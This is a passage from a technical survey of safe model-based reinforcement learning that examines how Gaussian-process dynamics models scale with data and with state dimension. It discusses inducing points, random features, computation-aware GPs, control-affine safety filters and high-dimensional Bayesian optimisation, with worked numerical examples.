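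Zhao and colleagues avoid a backup policy by using a safety index, a number that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. Their safeguard makes the smallest change to each proposed action that keeps the index low enough. But the safety guarantee needs data from a grid over the whole state space, collected before learning begins. For a simulated robot arm with two joints and four state coordinates, this took 2,516 samples. For more complex simulated robots, they switched to a deep GP, and they acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applied. The deep GP reduced violations to about 1% of those of an unprotected learner.

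*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead learns the backup policy, training it to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and keeps the same failure budget per step. As the backup policy improves, the shield can accept more actions. The theorem still assumes that the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state, which an untrained one usually is not. Only the version given the exact transition probabilities guarantees safety from the beginning of training. The proofs cover systems with a finite number of states, and for larger problems the method predicts with a neural network, DreamerV3, instead of a GP.

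## What more data costs

With only 1,000 data points, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield took over a second to check an action. A machine that acts 50 times a second records 1,000 transitions in 20 seconds and a million in less than six hours. Continuous-control benchmarks commonly allow a million transitions, and the algorithms SAMBA was compared with used that many. An exact GP cannot handle a million data points on an ordinary computer. Approximate GPs can, and so can exact ones on enough graphics processors (GPUs), but some approximations change the standard deviation that safety depends on.

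### The cost of an exact GP

Both posterior formulas contain the inverse of $K+\sigma_w^2I$, a matrix of $n^2$ numbers. Software usually factorises this matrix instead of inverting it:

$$K+\sigma_w^2I=LL^\top,$$

where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. This Cholesky factorisation takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations. From $L$ the computer calculates the weights $\boldsymbol\alpha=(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m)$ once and keeps them. For a new input $z$,

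$$\mu_n(z)=m(z)+\mathbf k(z)^\top\boldsymbol\alpha,\qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-\mathbf v^\top\mathbf v\quad\text{with}\quad L\mathbf v=\mathbf k(z).$$

The mean takes about $n$ operations. The variance takes about $n^2$, because the computer has to solve for a new $\mathbf v$ at every input.

Each state coordinate has its own length-scales, and so its own covariance matrix. When the length-scales are being fitted, each optimiser step changes the matrix, so 100 steps for four coordinates require 400 factorisations. Adding one measurement with the settings fixed takes only about $n^2$ operations per matrix, because the old factor can be reused.

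A planner makes many predictions to choose each action, which multiplies the computation. The planner in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 500 candidate plans of 50 steps each time it chooses an action for a cart and pole. It doesn't use a GP, but a GP planner of the same size would need 25,000 predictions for each of four coordinates, or 100,000 per action. The table assumes a trillion operations per second and leaves out the time for evaluating the kernel and moving data.

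| Transitions | Kernel matrix | One factorisation | 100,000 means | 100,000 variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 0.3 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 0.3 s | 1 ms | 10 s |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 3.9 days | 0.1 s | 28 hours |

With 10,000 transitions, the 400 factorisations take about two minutes, which is acceptable between episodes. With a million, they take more than four years. Real-time control limits the number of data points far more than memory does. A controller with 20 milliseconds for each decision can calculate 100,000 variances only if it has at most about 450 data points. A computer 100 times faster would raise that limit to 4,500. The miniature racing car's controller avoided the problem by improving one plan instead of comparing 500, and by using ten inducing points.

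### Inducing points

Titsias introduced the most widely used form of inducing points in 2009. The method keeps a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at $m$ chosen inputs and makes every prediction from those values. Fitting it to $n$ transitions takes time proportional to $nm^2$ and memory proportional to $nm$, as Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*. For a million transitions and 1,000 inducing points, that means 8 GB of memory instead of 8 TB. In 2013, Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence developed a version that trains on small random batches, so the computation per training step depends only on $m$.

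If $S$ is the covariance of the values at the inducing points, the predicted variance is

$$k(z,z)-\mathbf k_m^\top K_m^{-1}\mathbf k_m+\mathbf k_m^\top K_m^{-1}S\,K_m^{-1}\mathbf k_m,$$

where $\mathbf k_m$ and $K_m$ hold kernel values for the inducing points instead of the data. The first two terms give the uncertainty that would remain if the values at the inducing points were known exactly. Far from every inducing point, the variance returns to its prior value, which is cautious. At an inducing point the first two terms cancel, leaving only $S$, and $S$ can be much too small.

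Suppose 100 measurements of a push of 3 on the cart give an average change in velocity of 0.9. For a push of 5, two length-scales away, the exact GP predicts 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.99. The correlation between the responses to the two pushes is 0.135. An approximation with a single inducing point at 5 sets the response to a push of 3 to exactly 0.135 times the response to a push of 5. The 100 measurements then count as precise, indirect evidence about a push that nobody has tried, and the approximation predicts 6.6 for it, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

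Training would normally move the inducing point to 3, where the approximation is almost exact. But Wenger and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a trained model still has almost no variance at an inducing point far from the data. They expect this to happen more often with more input dimensions.

Inducing points can also make a model too uncertain. In a one-dimensional test with 2,000 points, Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025) found in *gp2Scale* that three inducing-point methods smoothed away rapid oscillations and overstated the uncertainty. Wenger and colleagues found that Hensman's version typically overestimates the measurement noise. A safe learner would then treat some of its epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric and have less reason to explore. Because the estimated uncertainty can be too large or too small, multiplying every standard deviation by a larger constant isn't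 a reliable fix.

Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem assumes calibrated GPs, but their software uses Titsias's approximation, which they found more effective than Hensman's. The proof does not cover the difference between this approximation and the exact GP.

### Random features and local models

Random Fourier features replace the kernel by an average of cosines. For the squared-exponential kernel with $\sigma_f=1$,

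$$k(z,z')\approx\frac2P\sum_{j=1}^{P/2}\cos\big(\theta_j^\top(z-z')\big),$$

where the frequencies $\theta_j$ are random draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\ell$. Each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine, so the GP becomes a linear regression with $P$ weights. The computer only has to store a $P\times P$ matrix, to which it adds every new transition.

Once the data determine all $P$ weights, the approximate model is certain everywhere, including far from the data. With the cart's original two measurements, at pushes of 1 and 3, and a single frequency, $\theta=1$, the exact GP has a standard deviation of 1.00 at a push of 6, but the approximation has 0.11. The approximation's standard deviation never exceeds 0.13, however large the push. This problem, which researchers call variance starvation, also occurs with 100 features once there are enough varied measurements to determine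 100 weights.

Local models use only the measurements nearest to the input. A prediction from 50 neighbours takes about 42,000 operations, plus the search for the neighbours. With the same kernel settings, its variance is never smaller than the exact GP's, because conditioning a Gaussian on more data never increases its variance. The same is true of predictions from the racing car's data dictionary, which is also a subset of the measurements.

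A related method, the Vecchia approximation, was among the most accurate in Noack and colleagues' tests. On ten million temperature measurements, its error was about half that of Hensman's inducing points.

A local model's prediction jumps whenever a new neighbour replaces an old one, which disrupts a controller that plans by following gradients. The confidence theorem also assumes one growing dataset, so choosing a different subset for each prediction would need a separate proof.

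### Exact GPs on a million points

Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, avoided factorising or storing the full kernel matrix. They used conjugate gradients, a method that starts with a guess for $\boldsymbol\alpha$ and improves it repeatedly. Each step multiplies the kernel matrix by a vector, which takes about $n^2$ operations, and far fewer than $n$ steps are usually enough. The matrix is computed one block at a time and each block is discarded after use, so memory use grows only in proportion to $n$. Several GPUs can work on different blocks at once.

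"Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points" reports training an exact GP on 1.3 million measurements of household electricity use in 72 minutes on eight GPUs. Its typical error was 0.055 standard deviations of the data, compared with 0.084 for Hensman's approximate method with 1,024 inducing points. The exact GP had the lowest error on ten of twelve datasets. In tests that varied the amount of training data on three datasets, an exact GP with less than a quarter of the data was more accurate than the approximations with all of it.

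The results for uncertainty are less favourable to the exact GP. Wang and colleagues also report a score based on the probability each model gave to the test data, which penalises a wrong variance as well as a wrong mean. By this score, one of the approximations beat the exact GP on seven of the twelve datasets. On the electricity data, the exact GP's score corresponds to a predicted standard deviation of about 0.34, six times its typical error, probably because the researchers had set a lower limit on the noise for this dataset to keep the calculation stable. Intervals that are too wide are safe but slow down exploration.

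### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

The best answer to the problem of understated variance is to include the approximation's own error in it. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, describe a family of methods that do this. Instead of all $n$ measurements, the model uses $i$ weighted sums of them. If the columns of a matrix $A$ hold the weights, the variance is

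$$k(z,z)-\mathbf k(z)^\top A\big(A^\top(K+\sigma_w^2I)A\big)^{-1}A^\top\mathbf k(z).$$

This is the variance of an exact GP conditioned only on those sums, so it is never smaller than the variance of the GP conditioned on every measurement. The difference between the two variances is the computational uncertainty, which shrinks with each additional sum and reaches zero after at most $n$ independent sums.

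The cart shows how this differs from random features. The last column comes from a model given only the total of the two measurements.

| Push | Exact GP | One random frequency | Total of the measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 3 (measured) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Both approximations lose information. The random-feature model is overconfident between and beyond the measurements, whereas the computation-aware model is too uncertain at the measured pushes, where a mistake is least dangerous.

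Wenger and colleagues also prove that the combined variance gives the largest possible error for any function up to a given RKHS norm. This corresponds to the first term of $\beta_n$ in the confidence theorem. A safety guarantee would also need the second term, which accounts for measurement noise. The comparison with the exact GP holds only for fixed kernel settings.

The 2022 method takes time proportional to $n^2i$. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* reduced this to linear growth in $n$ by putting each measurement into only one of 512 sums and learning the weights together with the length-scales. With this method, one GPU took about four and a half hours to process 1.84 million measurements of electricity use, compared with a little over five for Hensman's method. The two were equally accurate on that dataset, but the computation-aware GP's 95% intervals contained closer to 95% of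 the test data. On a road dataset with 391,000 points, the computation-aware GP had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.277 for Hensman's method, in about the same time. On a small bicycle-rental dataset, however, Titsias's method clearly beat it.

*Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024) applies the idea to control. It uses the combined uncertainty to estimate a region of attraction and design a stable controller for robots with limited computing power. It uses the quadratic-time version, which, according to the paper, requires more computation than inducing points.

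### Results from 2025 and 2026

Noack and colleagues trained an exact GP on ten million temperature measurements from the United States. A full kernel matrix of that size would occupy 800 TB. They chose kernels that are exactly zero for many pairs of inputs, so most entries need no storage. The computer still has to calculate every entry to find the zeros. With the kernel they used for the temperatures, the GP's predictions have their full prior variance at inputs beyond a certain distance from all the data.

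One training iteration took 477 seconds on 1,024 GPUs. The researchers could run only about 100 iterations on the full dataset and estimate that a complete run would take a week. The GP's error was 2.851, hardly better than the Vecchia approximation's 2.860, and both figures come from a single run. The researchers recommend approximations where time or hardware is limited.

| Work | Data points | Inputs | GPUs | Training time |
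|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.3 million | 9 | 8 | 72 minutes |
| Wenger and colleagues | 1.84 million | 7 | 1 | 4.5 hours |
| Noack and colleagues | 10 million | 3 | 1,024 | about a week (estimate) |

Other recent work does more with less powerful hardware. In *nuGPR*, Zhao and Sarin (2025) report needing as little as half the training time and a twelfth of the peak memory of the best earlier GPU software. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025), a dissertation, builds all its new methods on iterative solvers, the family that includes conjugate gradients. *Low-rank Low Precision Training of Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses single precision, which stores each number in four bytes instead of eight. On nine large datasets, its method matched the reference accuracy in much less training time, though some datasets needed a more detailed approximation than others.

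### Replacing the GP with control-affine features

Zhou and colleagues reject GPs for online control because training takes too much computation. They also object that earlier safe learners ignored a common property of robots, that the change in state is linear in the action:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t)+G(x_t)\,u_t.$$

Robot arms, quadrotors and cart-pole systems all have this control-affine form. The method starts with an inaccurate physical model and learns the model's error using 100 random features per coordinate, keeping the learned error linear in the action. A planner proposes an action, and a safety filter finds the nearest action that satisfies the constraint.

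The constraint uses a barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe set and negative outside. The filter requires

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)+s,$$

with $\gamma=0.7$, so that the system can approach the boundary only gradually. Zhou and colleagues expect random features to understate the variance, so they take the margin $s$ from past prediction errors instead. This is conformal prediction. With 100 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, $s$ is the second-largest error. An adaptive version changes the rate used in this calculation whenever a new error falls inside or outside the margin.

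The method was tested 100 times on each of two simulated systems. The model of the cart and pole had wrong values for both masses and the pole's length. For the quadrotor, which has nine state coordinates, the model had the wrong mass and the wind was unknown.

| | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no violation, no safety filter | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with no violation, filter without margin | 19% | 0% |
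| Runs with no violation, filter with margin | 100% | 98% |
| Time to solve the filter's problem | 0.38 ms | 0.44 ms |
| The same with ordinary random features | 2.51 ms | 3.27 ms |

The margin matters, and the results are better than the guarantee requires. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 2% per step would allow a violation in 87% of 100-step runs.

The experiment provides less evidence about GPs because it doesn't include one. The filter is about seven times faster than with ordinary random features because a linear dependence on the action makes the problem convex, so any local solution is the best one. A GP can have the same structure, since a kernel that is linear in the action makes its mean linear in the action too. The times in the table also exclude the planner, which makes most of the predictions.

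The margin is also a single number for all states. If a robot has only moved slowly, its recorded errors are small, so the margin is still small when it first moves fast. The method can widen the margin only after its predictions have failed, whereas a GP with suitable length-scales gives a larger standard deviation for fast movement before the robot tries it. However, the controller does not have to calculate a variance for any of its 25,000 predicted states.

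### What remains for real-time control

Memory no longer limits GPs to about 10,000 transitions, and a single fit to a million takes a few hours on suitable hardware. A safe learner has to refit its model as data arrive, but it can tolerate the delay because the confidence theorem holds for every number of measurements. As long as the system itself isn't changing, the controller can keep using its last model, with wider intervals, while another computer fits the next one.

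After 3.4 hours of preparatory calculation, Wang and colleagues' largest GP took 958 milliseconds to compute 1,000 means and variances on one GPU. At that rate, the planner's 100,000 predictions would take 96 seconds. Newer GPUs are faster, but the controller needs the predictions within 20 milliseconds.

With $m$ inducing points or random features, computing a variance takes about $m^2$ operations regardless of dataset size. The earlier limit of 450 data points then becomes a limit of 450 on $m$, which restricts how complicated the learned function can be. A limit of 450 is plenty for some systems, since four inducing points per output were enough for Badakis and colleagues' quadrotor.

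A computation-aware GP needs the kernel value for every measurement, so its predictions still slow down as data accumulate. At a trillion operations per second, computing 100,000 variances would take about 0.2 seconds with 1.84 million measurements and 512 sums, and about 8 milliseconds with 10,000 measurements and 256 sums, not counting the extra work of evaluating the kernel. By this estimate, a fast controller could use over 20 times as much data with a computation-aware GP as with an exact one, and the approximate variances would never fall below the exact ones.

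The guarantee itself is harder to scale. The confidence theorem applies to an exact GP with a known kernel, and it doesn't automatically extend to approximations. In the faster computation-aware method, for example, the weighted sums depend on the measured values, and a proof would have to account for that. The large experiments don't show that the models are calibrated well enough for safe exploration, which needs calibration even at inputs the system has not reached yet. Wang and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues measured average performance on randomly held-out data, which mostly lie among the training data.

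## What more dimensions cost

A GP's prediction at an input depends mainly on measurements near it. A system with more state coordinates and actions has more possible inputs, so the same amount of data leaves more of them far from any measurement. How fast this becomes a problem as dimensions are added depends on how much the dynamics vary along each one.

### Counting the places to visit

Suppose the length-scale for each input is one fifth of that input's range. A measurement then carries little information about points more than a fifth of the range away along any axis, so a GP that has to predict everywhere needs data from roughly every cell of a grid with five cells per axis. A pendulum has three inputs (angle, angular velocity and torque), so its grid has $5^3=125$ cells. Hopper has 14 inputs (11 state coordinates and three torques), so its grid has $5^{14}$ cells, about 6.1 billion.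 At 50 transitions per second, each in a new cell, covering the grid would take 2.5 seconds for the pendulum and almost four years for Hopper.

Distances grow with the number of inputs $d$. In a box with sides of length 1, the squared distance between two random points averages $d/6$. At that distance, the squared-exponential kernel gives a correlation of

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{12\,\ell^2}\Big),$$

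which for $\ell=0.2$ is 0.002 with three inputs and $2\times10^{-13}$ with 14. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, show the same effect for a length-scale of 0.5. With 18 inputs, they needed about 3,000 evenly spread points before the GP's information gain differed visibly from that of completely unrelated measurements. With 24 inputs, 5,000 points were not enough.

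With a calibrated GP, adding dimensions first takes away a safe learner's ability to explore, rather than making it dangerous. The GP's standard deviation stays near the prior value almost everywhere, so the learner stays close to its starting set.

The count also applies to models other than GPs. If the dynamics could differ from cell to cell, no model could predict what happens in an unvisited cell. But real dynamics are often simpler. PILCO's unicycle also had 14 inputs, and PILCO learned to balance it from 20 to 30 seconds of data. The figure of 6.1 billion cells comes from assuming that, everywhere in the space, the dynamics may change over a fifth of each axis and the model has to be accurate.

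### Information gain and wider intervals

The maximum information gain $\gamma_N$, which sets the multiplier $\beta$ in the confidence theorem, also grows faster with more inputs. For $N$ measurements, *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) gives the upper limits

$$\gamma_N=O\big((\ln N)^{d+1}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma_N=O\Big(N^{\frac{d}{2\nu+d}}(\ln N)^{\frac{2\nu}{2\nu+d}}\Big)$$

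for the squared-exponential kernel and the Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$.

The Matérn limit from Srinivas and colleagues was much looser, with $d(d+1)$ in the exponent where $d$ now stands. Vakili and colleagues improved it in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) and showed that the new rate is tight up to logarithmic factors, so no proof can remove the dependence on $d$. For very smooth kernels such as the squared-exponential, *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026) derives a tight rate, correcting the exponent in an earlier lower limit.

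For a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$, the exponents of $N$ are:

| Inputs | Cells at $\ell=1/5$ | Exponent, Srinivas and colleagues | Exponent, Vakili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 6.1 billion | 0.98 | 0.74 |

With 10,000 measurements, $\gamma$ is roughly 32 for the pendulum's three inputs and 890 for Hopper's 14, leaving out constants and logarithms. If $B=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the multiplier $\beta$ rises from about 10 to about 43, which makes the intervals about four times as wide for the same standard deviation. This is a serious handicap, but a smaller one than a standard deviation that hardly shrinks at all.

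The squared-exponential rate, $(\ln N)^{d+1}$, is a useful limit on information gain only once it falls below $N$, since information gain never grows faster than in proportion to $N$ anyway. With the constant set to 1, this takes about 5,500 measurements for three inputs, 24 million for five, and $10^{27}$ for 14.

### A condition that fails on a pendulum

Vignola and colleagues prove that their safe learner also finishes. After finitely many episodes, it has a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can reach through safe changes. With $T$ steps per episode and a constant $C$ that depends on the problem, the limit on the number of episodes is the smallest $n$ for which

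$$n\ge C\,\frac{\gamma_{nT}^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $\gamma_N^3$ grew as fast as the number of data points $N$, there might be no such $n$. They therefore assume that it grows more slowly, as it does for Matérn kernels that are smooth enough.

The required smoothness follows from the rates above. For a Matérn kernel, $\gamma_N^3$ grows like $N^{3d/(2\nu+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is below 1 only if $3d<2\nu+d$, that is, $\nu>d$. A Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ meets this condition with one or two inputs but fails on a pendulum, which has three. Hopper has 14 inputs, so it would need $\nu>14$, which means functions that are at least 14 times differentiable.

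Even where the condition holds, the limit can be enormous. Solving the inequality for $n$ gives

$$n\propto\varepsilon^{-(2\nu+d)/(\nu-d)}.$$

For $\nu=5/2$, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ multiplies the limit on episodes by 16 with one input and by 16,384 with two. The squared-exponential kernel meets the condition for any number of inputs. But with three inputs and the constant again set to 1, $\gamma_N^3$ does not fall below $N$ until about $10^{20}$ measurements.

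These numbers reflect the proof more than the algorithm's actual behavior. An algorithm may finish long before its guaranteed limit, or finish even when the theorem gives no limit. The safety theorem in the same paper doesn't use the condition on $\gamma$, so its guarantee holds for any number of inputs.

A theorem about reward alone depends less on dimension. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that the total reward lost over $T$ steps of learning grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Since $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ for every Matérn kernel, the average loss per step goes to zero. For $\nu=5/2$, the paper's rate is $T^{13/18}$, which corresponds to four inputs. At that rate, halving the average loss takes about 12 times as many steps, compared with about 190 times as many for 14 inputs.

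### Impacts and other jumps

The dynamics discussed so far have been smooth, but contact makes the transition function nearly discontinuous. When a foot is about to hit the ground, a tiny difference in its height decides whether its velocity reverses within the next time step. A GP can fail to model this even with a single input.

Suppose the outcome is −1 on one side of a contact and +1 on the other, and a robot has measured it twice on each side, at 0.5 and 1.5 length-scales from the contact. With a squared-exponential kernel, $\sigma_f=1$ and a noise level of 0.1, the GP predicts 0 at the contact, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true value just beside it is −1 or +1, more than seven standard deviations away. The confidence theorem does not apply here, because a function with a jump has an infinite RKHS norm.

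A shorter length-scale would make the GP less confident near the contact. But a standard kernel has the same length-scales everywhere, so the GP would also need more data in the smooth parts of the state space. Halving every length-scale multiplies the number of length-scale-sized cells by eight with three inputs and by 16,384 with 14. If the robot can sense contact, using separate GPs for the air and the ground reduces the extra data needed, though the controller must still predict when contact will begin or end.

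In *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2016), Calandra, Peters, Rasmussen and Deisenroth report that standard GPs perform poorly on step functions and on robot data with contacts. To address this, they passed the inputs through a neural network before the kernel and trained both together. Such a network can stretch the input space around a jump, so that the function varies smoothly over the kernel's inputs.

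Neural networks have trouble with contacts too. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021), Parmar, Halm and Posa varied only the stiffness of a simulated contact. Greater stiffness made training harder, reduced accuracy on new data and increased the amount of data needed. Impacts are therefore hard for learned dynamics models in general, but with a GP, the theorem behind its confidence bounds also no longer applies.

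### Bayesian optimisation with thousands of inputs

The best evidence that GPs can work with many inputs comes from Bayesian optimisation, where the GP predicts a design's score from its parameters. For years, researchers considered about 20 inputs the practical limit. Hvarfner and colleagues far exceeded that limit with a standard GP by changing only a few of the model's settings, chiefly the prior on its length-scales.

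"Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions" uses a prior whose expected length-scales grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Distances between points grow at the same rate. The most likely length-scale is 0.5 for six inputs, 0.77 for 14 and about 16 for 6,392. With these length-scales, the correlation between two random points a typical distance apart is about 0.14 for any number of inputs. Under this prior, each input is expected to matter less when there are more of them, which keeps the function's overall complexity roughly constant.

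They compared this GP with specialised methods on five practical tasks, using 20 runs each (ten for the slowest method). The last column comes from *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025), which counts the inputs that were not at the edge of their range in the best designs.

| Task | Inputs | Result of the standard GP | Dominant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
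| Mopta08, the mass of a car | 124 | second | about 31 |
| Lasso-DNA, settings of a regression | 180 | best | about 69 |
| SVM, settings of a classifier | 388 | best | not counted |
| Ant, a simulated robot | 888 | second | not counted |
| Humanoid, a simulated robot | 6,392 | best | not counted |

The result held up when *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on these tasks and a sixth with 60 inputs, using 1,000 trials per run for most methods and more than 250 days of computing in total. The paper found no compelling evidence that a more complex model, such as a Bayesian neural network, beats a well-implemented GP on such problems. On artificial test functions, however, the ranking was unstable, and a different method won by a wide margin on each of three problems.

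So there is no fixed limit of 20 inputs. But none of these GPs is a dynamics model. For the two robots, the inputs are a controller's parameters and the output is its total reward, so the GP does not predict individual movements. Predicting the next state might be easier or harder, depending on the robot.

### Finding an optimum and bounding an error

An optimiser needs a model that helps it find better designs, and a wrong prediction wastes one trial. But a safety check needs an interval that contains the true value at every state the plan might reach, and one failure may break the machine.

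Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) show in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that a model can guide a search well without being the most accurate predictor across the whole input space. They replaced the usual kernel with a linear one, after mapping the inputs onto a sphere to stop the search from running to the edges. With this model, the search matched the best optimisers on tasks with 60 to 6,392 inputs. But when they trained models on 400 evenly spread points and tested them on 100 others, the linear model generally predicted worse than a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. The two were about equally accurate when the training and test points came from an optimiser's own search. A likely reason is that the search stays in a small region, where even a curved function is nearly a straight line.

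In *BO-Arena*, the sixth-task study, a GP fitted only to the latest 100 results was competitive with a much more complicated method that used all the data, on problems with about 20,000 trials. Such a GP can still be used to choose a good next trial, but without the other 99.5% of the measurements, it can no longer predict what is safe in most of the places where it once could.

Researchers disagree about how much the search depends on staying local. Papenmeier and colleagues credit success at around 1,000 inputs to local search rather than to an accurate model. *BO-Arena* found that Hvarfner's method did equally well without the mechanisms that keep new trials near the best earlier ones. These results are compatible if the method searches locally even without those mechanisms, and neither is evidence that the GP is accurate everywhere.

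The length-scales are the main obstacle to using such a GP for safety. Papenmeier and colleagues generated a random function with 50 inputs and a true length-scale of 1, then fitted a GP with a common prior that peaks at 1/3. Even after 1,000 measurements, the estimate stayed at the prior's peak. Without a prior, the estimates varied widely. When the fit started from a length-scale of 0.69, a software default, the gradient of the marginal likelihood vanished on the two robot tasks, so the length-scales never moved and the optimiser searched more or less at random. Starting at $\sqrt d/10$ solved the problem. In such cases the user's assumptions largely determine the size of every standard deviation, which is acceptable for optimisation but not for a safety proof.

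A wrong length-scale also does more harm as the number of inputs grows. With one input, a length-scale of 1.4 instead of 1 raised the norm of a smooth bump from 1 to 1.9. If the GP makes the same error for every input, the norm of the corresponding bump is 6.7 with three inputs and about 7,400 with 14. Since $\beta$ is at least as large as $B$, the proven intervals would then extend at least that many standard deviations on each side. A length-scale that is too short is less harmful, but with $\ell=0.5$ the norm for 14 inputs is still 18.

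An optimiser can fail even in two dimensions. Papenmeier and colleagues gave a GP the correct length-scale of 0.025 for a function of two inputs. Cells of that width divide the input space into 1,600 parts. In 100 trials, the search stayed local and missed the optimum.

### Adding up small functions

An engineer who knows something about the structure of the dynamics can build it into the kernel. An additive kernel assumes that the function is a sum of parts, each with only a few inputs:

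$$f(z)=\sum_g f_g(z_g),\qquad k(z,z')=\sum_g k_g(z_g,z'_g).$$

If 14 inputs split into seven pairs, the data have to cover seven grids of 25 cells each, or 175 cells in total instead of 6.1 billion. The information gain then grows about as fast as it would with two inputs, so a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ meets Vignola and colleagues' condition again.

The additive assumption is dangerous if it is false. Suppose a car's response depends on speed and steering, and the data cover slow gentle turns, fast gentle turns and slow sharp turns, each measured once with a noise level of 0.1. An additive GP predicts a fast sharp turn by adding the second and third results and subtracting the first, and gives a standard deviation of about 0.17. An ordinary GP on both inputs gives 1.00 if the three measurements are at least three length-scales from the fast sharp turn. The additive model therefore gives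 low uncertainty for the combination of speed and steering that makes a car skid. In a robot arm too, the effect of a shoulder torque depends on the elbow angle, so those inputs cannot go into separate parts.

In Hvarfner and colleagues' comparison, the standard GP did better than an additive method that splits the inputs at random. They still expect additive methods to do better where prior knowledge supports the split, but advise against assuming a split only because the problem has many inputs.

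### Ignoring inputs that hardly matter

If only three of 14 inputs affect an outcome, 125 cells are enough. Engineers often know which inputs to leave out, such as a racing car's position on the track. When they don't, the GP can learn a very long length-scale for each unimportant input. On artificial functions with four or six important inputs among many, Hvarfner and colleagues' GP was beaten only by SAASBO, whose prior makes it likely that most inputs are irrelevant.

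Some of the success in the table may have the same cause. On Mopta08, only about a quarter of the inputs were dominant. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that such benchmarks are simpler than their number of inputs suggests, and that researchers may be tuning their methods to this simplicity.

To a safe learner, an input can seem irrelevant only because it has never varied. A car that has only driven straight ahead has no data on sharp steering. If the GP fits a long length-scale to the steering angle, it will predict the outcome of a sharp turn with low uncertainty, even though the car has never made one.

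### Learning the features

Calandra and colleagues' network is an example of a deep kernel, which compares learned features $\varphi(z)$ instead of the raw inputs:

$$k(z,z')=\tilde k\big(\varphi(z),\varphi(z')\big).$$

If two features describe everything that matters, the GP has a two-dimensional problem however many sensors there are. Vignola and colleagues point out that the information gain depends only on the features, provided they are bounded. The theory therefore allows a neural network to compute the features if it is trained beforehand, for example in a simulator, and the real dynamics have a small norm under the resulting kernel. It does not cover a network that trains on the same data as the GP, because the kernel then changes with the measurements.

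Training on the same data also leads to overfitting. Leaving measurement noise aside, the signal variance that maximises the marginal likelihood is

$$\hat\sigma_f^2=\tfrac1n\,\mathbf y^\top K^{-1}\mathbf y,$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix for $\sigma_f=1$. With this value, the data-fit term equals $-n/2$ for every network. Training can then improve only the complexity term, which rewards a network for making the measurements strongly correlated. A GP with a few length-scales has limited room to do this. A network with thousands of weights can rearrange the training inputs almost freely, and it may also place an unfamiliar state next to a familiar one, where the GP's standard deviation is small.

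Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that deep kernel learning can overfit more than an ordinary neural network. Averaging over many plausible networks corrected this but required more computation.

### The region a policy visits

A controller rarely needs a model of the whole state space. An episode of 200 steps visits at most 200 cells, no matter how many inputs there are, and a policy that works well often returns to the same cells.

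Vignola and colleagues' algorithm adds up the GP's standard deviations along the trajectory predicted for each policy. It stops exploring when this sum is no longer above a threshold for any policy it classifies as safe, so the dynamics can remain unknown in states those policies never reach. The limit on the number of episodes doesn't reflect this reduction in exploration, because it still uses the maximum information gain over all inputs.

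If the controller computes the information gain from its actual data, as Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe do, the multiplier is smaller when the measurements are clustered. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, a thousand measurements, all far apart, have an information gain of about 2,300. If they come from only 20 distant places, with 50 at each, the gain is 85. In the formula for $\beta$, with $B=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and Hopper's 11 state coordinates, the lower gain reduces the multiplier from 69 to about 15.

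A local model helps only while the system stays in the region the model covers. A robot that has learned to stand has almost no data about running, but to learn to run safely, it needs accurate predictions for states its current policy never visits.

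## Neural ensembles as the replacement

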